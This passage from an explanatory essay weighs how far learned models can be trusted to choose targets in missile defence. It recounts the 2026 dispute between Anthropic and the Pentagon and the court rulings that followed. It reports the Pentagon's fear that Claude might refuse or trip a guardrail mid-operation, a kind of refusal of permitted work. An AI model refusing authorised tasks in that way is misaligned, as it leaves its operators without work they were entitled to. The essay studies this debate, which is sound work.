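If the model can also add targets that the fixed test rejected, the test no longer limits the number of false alarms. With about 100,000 harmless tracks, an error rate of 1 percent would add about 1,000 false alarms. A model that can only cancel shots might cancel every shot at a new type of missile, so the crew would need a way to switch it off.

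Public evidence from 2025 and 2026 does not settle how well learned models choose targets in combat. Ukraine's AI-assisted turrets have shot down jet drones, but the published results measure hits, not mistaken identifications. Ramos argues that AI works best in structured, repeatable settings with plenty of data, and that ground combat is the opposite. He describes a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009 in which radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. He authorized fire, and two American Rangers were wounded. The incident shows how hard the task is, but an experienced human made the mistake. Ramos acknowledges that software might have helped by flagging contradictions, and his essay offers no test data on whether a machine would have chosen better.

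The nuclear war game is also a poor guide to missile defense, because recommending a strategy and distinguishing a decoy from a warhead are different tasks. A fair trial would test a fixed rule, a learned model and a trained crew on the same recorded tracks, including tracks of object types new to all three, and all of their errors would be published.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The question of whether to trust learned models with weapons led to a contract dispute in 2026. Anthropic had supplied its AI model, Claude, to the US military for work such as intelligence analysis and planning, under terms that prohibited its use in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused.

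Missile defense became part of the quarrel even though both sides said they would allow it. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reports that Michael asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company would refuse to let its models help stop hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. The company called this "patently false" and said every version of its proposed contract had allowed missile defense.

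Michael's own account partly supports Anthropic. According to SecurityWeek, he said the company offered one exception for the missile case and another for drone swarms. He objected to working by exceptions because he could not predict every use of AI over the next 20 years. He also feared depending on one supplier. Fortune (2026) quotes him wondering what would happen if "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the middle of a fight. The Pentagon also argued that the government, not a company, should decide how the military uses its tools within the law. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Michael said he wanted a partner for autonomy that would "someday" be real, so the two men may have been describing different periods.

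Anthropic's main reason was that frontier AI systems were not yet reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons and would put soldiers and civilians at risk, as Amodei (2026) argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He also wrote that such weapons need oversight and guardrails that did not exist. But he called partially autonomous weapons vital, said that fully autonomous ones might also prove critical to national defense, and offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. The company's limit was therefore a judgment about current technology, and the company could in principle drop it if test results improved. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that operational decisions belong to the military and that the company's two exceptions concerned only broad areas of use.

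Differing definitions made agreement harder. Amodei described fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans out of the loop entirely. A missile defense system with a human supervisor might not fit that description and so might need no exception, but US policy classes it as an autonomous weapon if it selects its own targets.

In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred Claude from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work on them. A federal judge in California ruled against the government in August, finding that it had wanted to make a public example of the company. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another law. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority found enough evidence that Claude's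 restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge wrote that openly enforcing a contract's restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree. The court's decision will concern the government's power to exclude a supplier, not whether a learned model can safely choose targets.

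Part of the court's reasoning also matters for testing. Anthropic said it had no remote switch to disable Claude. The majority replied that the company shapes the model's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The same would be true of a learned model from any supplier, so engineers who had run 30,000 error-free trials on one version would need new evidence before trusting the next with a weapon.

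The dispute gives some support to the task-based view, because Anthropic was willing to allow missile defense but refused fully autonomous weapons in general. It also shows that one supplier's refusal can do little to maintain a limit. By Michael's account, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI all accepted the Pentagon's terms.
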